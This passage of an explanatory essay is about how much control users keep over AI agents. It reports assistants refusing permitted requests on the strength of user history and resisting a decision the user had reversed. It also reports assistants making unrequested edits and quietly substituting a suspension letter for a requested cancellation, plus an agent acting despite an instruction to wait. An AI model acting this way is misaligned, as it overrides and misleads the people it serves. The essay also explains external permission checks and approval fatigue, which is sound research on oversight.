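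Yue had asked for help with her inbox, so the agent didn't infer the task from her habits. It is still a clear case of lost actual control, because she could neither withhold permission nor stop the agent from where she was. A more reliable design would enforce permissions and stop commands outside the language model, as SpotMe does with its limit on participation. Meta does this in Muse, where a separate system called Sentinel allows an action, blocks it or refers it to the user. Sentinel's check doesn't depend on Muse retaining an instruction, but it can still fail if it classifies a harmful action as harmless.

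### Assistants that follow a user's history

An agent can also give more weight to what it has learned about its user than to the user's present request. *When History Overrides Intent* (Wei Yang, 2026) examined this problem. Among the 118 public reports in the paper, one described an assistant that refused to write another image prompt because its user had already announced several "final" attempts that day. The assistant treated the requests as procrastination. A programmer was delighted when an assistant refused to write a complete piece of code, but in that case the programmer had asked for the restriction earlier.

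Yang then tested six models in a scenario in which an executive had removed an employee. After ten rounds of conversation about the decision, the executive changed it and asked for a letter or announcement to carry out the new one. The models produced the document in 197 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 did so in all 45 of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 4. Without the earlier conversation, the five models that Yang could retest produced every document. When the models complied, 36 per cent of the documents contained changes that nobody had requested, such as an added apology.

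These figures measure how often models departed from an instruction, not how anyone felt about it. The runs also repeated a few artificial conversations, so they don't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

In a further experiment, 360 people in the United States managed an imaginary $10,000 investment. They used an AI assistant to write a letter supporting the company, then learned that the company's main backer had withdrawn most of its money. All of them decided to pull out and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant's scripted replies differed between groups. In one group, it supplied a letter that only suspended the investment and didn't point out the change.

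| The assistant's reply | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the cancellation | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Asks whether the user wants to hear its view first | 61% | 0% | 39% |
| Openly resists and cites their earlier work | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Writes a suspension instead | 12% | 75% | 13% |

People who received the wrong letter were no more likely than those who received the right one to think the assistant had questioned their decision or tried to change their mind. Yang didn't measure whether people felt in control, but these ratings suggest that software can redirect a decision without making people feel any pressure. People noticed more easily when the assistant resisted openly, and every letter sent afterwards followed the original instruction.

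The number of people misled is harder to determine. Of the 45 who sent the suspension, 34 said afterwards that they wanted to suspend. They may have accepted the letter's proposal, or adjusted their answer to match what they had sent. Even in the group that received the correct letter, 43 per cent later said they preferred to suspend. The clearest cases of failure are the 11 people who sent a suspension but still said they wanted to cancel.

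### Approval fatigue

Each participant had only one short letter to check, whereas an agent may send its user many approval requests a day. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading such requests because there are so many. Suppose an agent makes 20 requests a day and one in 500 is wrong. Its user will see a mistake about once every 25 days, after approving hundreds of correct requests. By then she may be approving requests out of habit without checking them, even though she can still refuse.

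Companies reduce the number of approval requests by letting users give lasting permission. xAI's documentation for a similar agent describes three buttons, "Allow once", "Always allow" and "Deny". "Always allow" can save a rule for matching actions, so a tired user might permit a whole class of actions just to dismiss one request. OpenAI's separate workplace agents require approval by default for actions that change something in a connected app, but for some apps this can be set to "Never ask".

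Requests for approval also need a rule for when the user doesn't answer. If xAI's agent started the work while the user was away, its request expires after about ten minutes. The agent doesn't treat her absence as consent, but she may return to find that something she wanted hasn't been done.

In Yang's experiment, fewer people completed the cancellation when the assistant first asked even one question, whether they wanted its opinion. Yang therefore recommends saving such questions for high-stakes decisions and showing any important departure from an instruction separately from the document. Participants received a general request to approve the letter and had to find the difference themselves. A notice reading "This letter suspends the investment instead of cancelling it" would have given them a specific change to approve or reject.

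### Adoption and felt control

Both companies have made their agents easy to try. Meta offers Muse free for most uses, and OpenAI extended dots to the Plus plan about nine weeks after launch. Ortiz says dots have been generally well received, which suggests that some people are willing to let software act for them.

Positive opinions of personal agents are limited evidence that users feel in control of them. Some users may have tried an agent only once or used it only to answer questions, and people who strongly dislike the idea probably never signed up. People can also prefer an automatic service while feeling less in control of it, as Barkhuus and Dey found with phones.

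Discomfort may also fade for reasons that have little to do with better control. In *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*, Engadget quotes Vishal Shah, who runs Meta's AI products, as saying that users have to get "more and more comfortable with giving it access to more". Some of Gumbo's participants became comfortable within days, partly because they forgot it was recording them.

No published study appears to have measured felt control among people who use Dots or Muse. The evidence from Gumbo comes from five people and a program that couldn't operate their computers, and Yang's participants used a scripted assistant with imaginary money. A survey of Muse or Dots users would fill part of the gap, but researchers would also need to test whether the agents' controls work. Yue might well have rated her control highly during the weeks when OpenClaw was handling her test inbox correctly,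 even though her instruction to wait was already as unsafe as it later proved on her main inbox.
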